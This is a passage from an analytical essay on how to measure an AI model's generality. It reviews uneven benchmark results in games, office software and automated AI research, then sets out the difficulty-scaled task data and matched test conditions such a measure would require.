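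Other recent results have similar gaps. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra wins 98 per cent of *Slay the Spire* runs at the base setting and 17 per cent at the hardest. This looks like the start of a success curve, but two points do not show where the decline happens, and one game has little breadth. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-5.5 third overall on a test of office software tasks and first in customer service, but only 20th of 28 models on tasks in Teams. These ranks show that its performance is uneven relative to other models. They do not show whether it fails easy tasks, because a model ranked 20th could still have a high success rate if all the models did well.

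Models are also uneven at research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement. Inventing such a method may be as hard as proving some theorems, so this failure need not count against generality. Mollick also finds that the gaps in Fable 5.2 are no longer simple errors. Its first version of a literature course was accurate but joyless, and the model didn't identify the problem until he pointed it out.

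### What data a generality value would need

An example with invented numbers shows why the difficulty of the failed tasks matters. Suppose a test has equal shares of mathematics and office work, and a model solves everything up to difficulty 9 in mathematics. If it solves office tasks only up to difficulty 3, its capability is 6 and its spread is 3. If it solves them up to 7 and fails only on subtle matters of judgement, its capability is 8 and its spread is 1. In both cases the model proves theorems but fails some office tasks, yet it is three times as general in the second.

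To tell them apart, researchers would need to measure the difficulty of both kinds of task on one scale. For each task, they could record how many qualified people succeed and how long those people take. They could also rate each requirement of a larger task separately, such as suggesting a research question and designing the experiment. For matters of taste, work could pass if independent editors accept it without knowing who produced it.

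The tasks would also have to resemble the work the criterion is about. Epoch AI describes a benchmark task in which an account manager has to prepare a quote for a client, and the request comes with a spreadsheet of prices. The task would be harder if the manager first had to find the prices and work out what the client wanted.

The comparison also requires a record of failures in mathematics. A published proof counts as one success, but calculating a success rate also requires the number of problems of similar difficulty that the model tried and failed to solve. The test conditions would have to match too. Each model in Epoch's October test had one attempt per task, with no human help. Comparing those results with the best of many attempts at a theorem would make office work look harder for the model than it is.

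The same people would have to take the whole test, because setting a bar for generality requires knowing the spread of each person's results. Many mathematicians would presumably fail some of Epoch's design tasks, and most designers would fail at research mathematics. Until researchers measure that spread, nobody can say whether a model with uneven abilities is more or less general than a typical expert.

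Even a modest study would need far more tasks than the 11 in Epoch's October test. Ten fields with ten levels of difficulty and five tasks at each level would make 500 tasks, and five attempts at each task would make 2,500 runs per model.

The hardest tasks would still be difficult to place on the scale. A conjecture that has been open for decades has no human solution time, so researchers can only give it a minimum difficulty. If the model that reaches 7 in office work reached 15 in mathematics instead of 9, its spread would rise from 1 to 4. Ending the scale at the reference group's highest level avoids this problem. Proofs beyond that level would then count neither for nor against the model, and the verdict would depend on how reliably it does work that people can already do.
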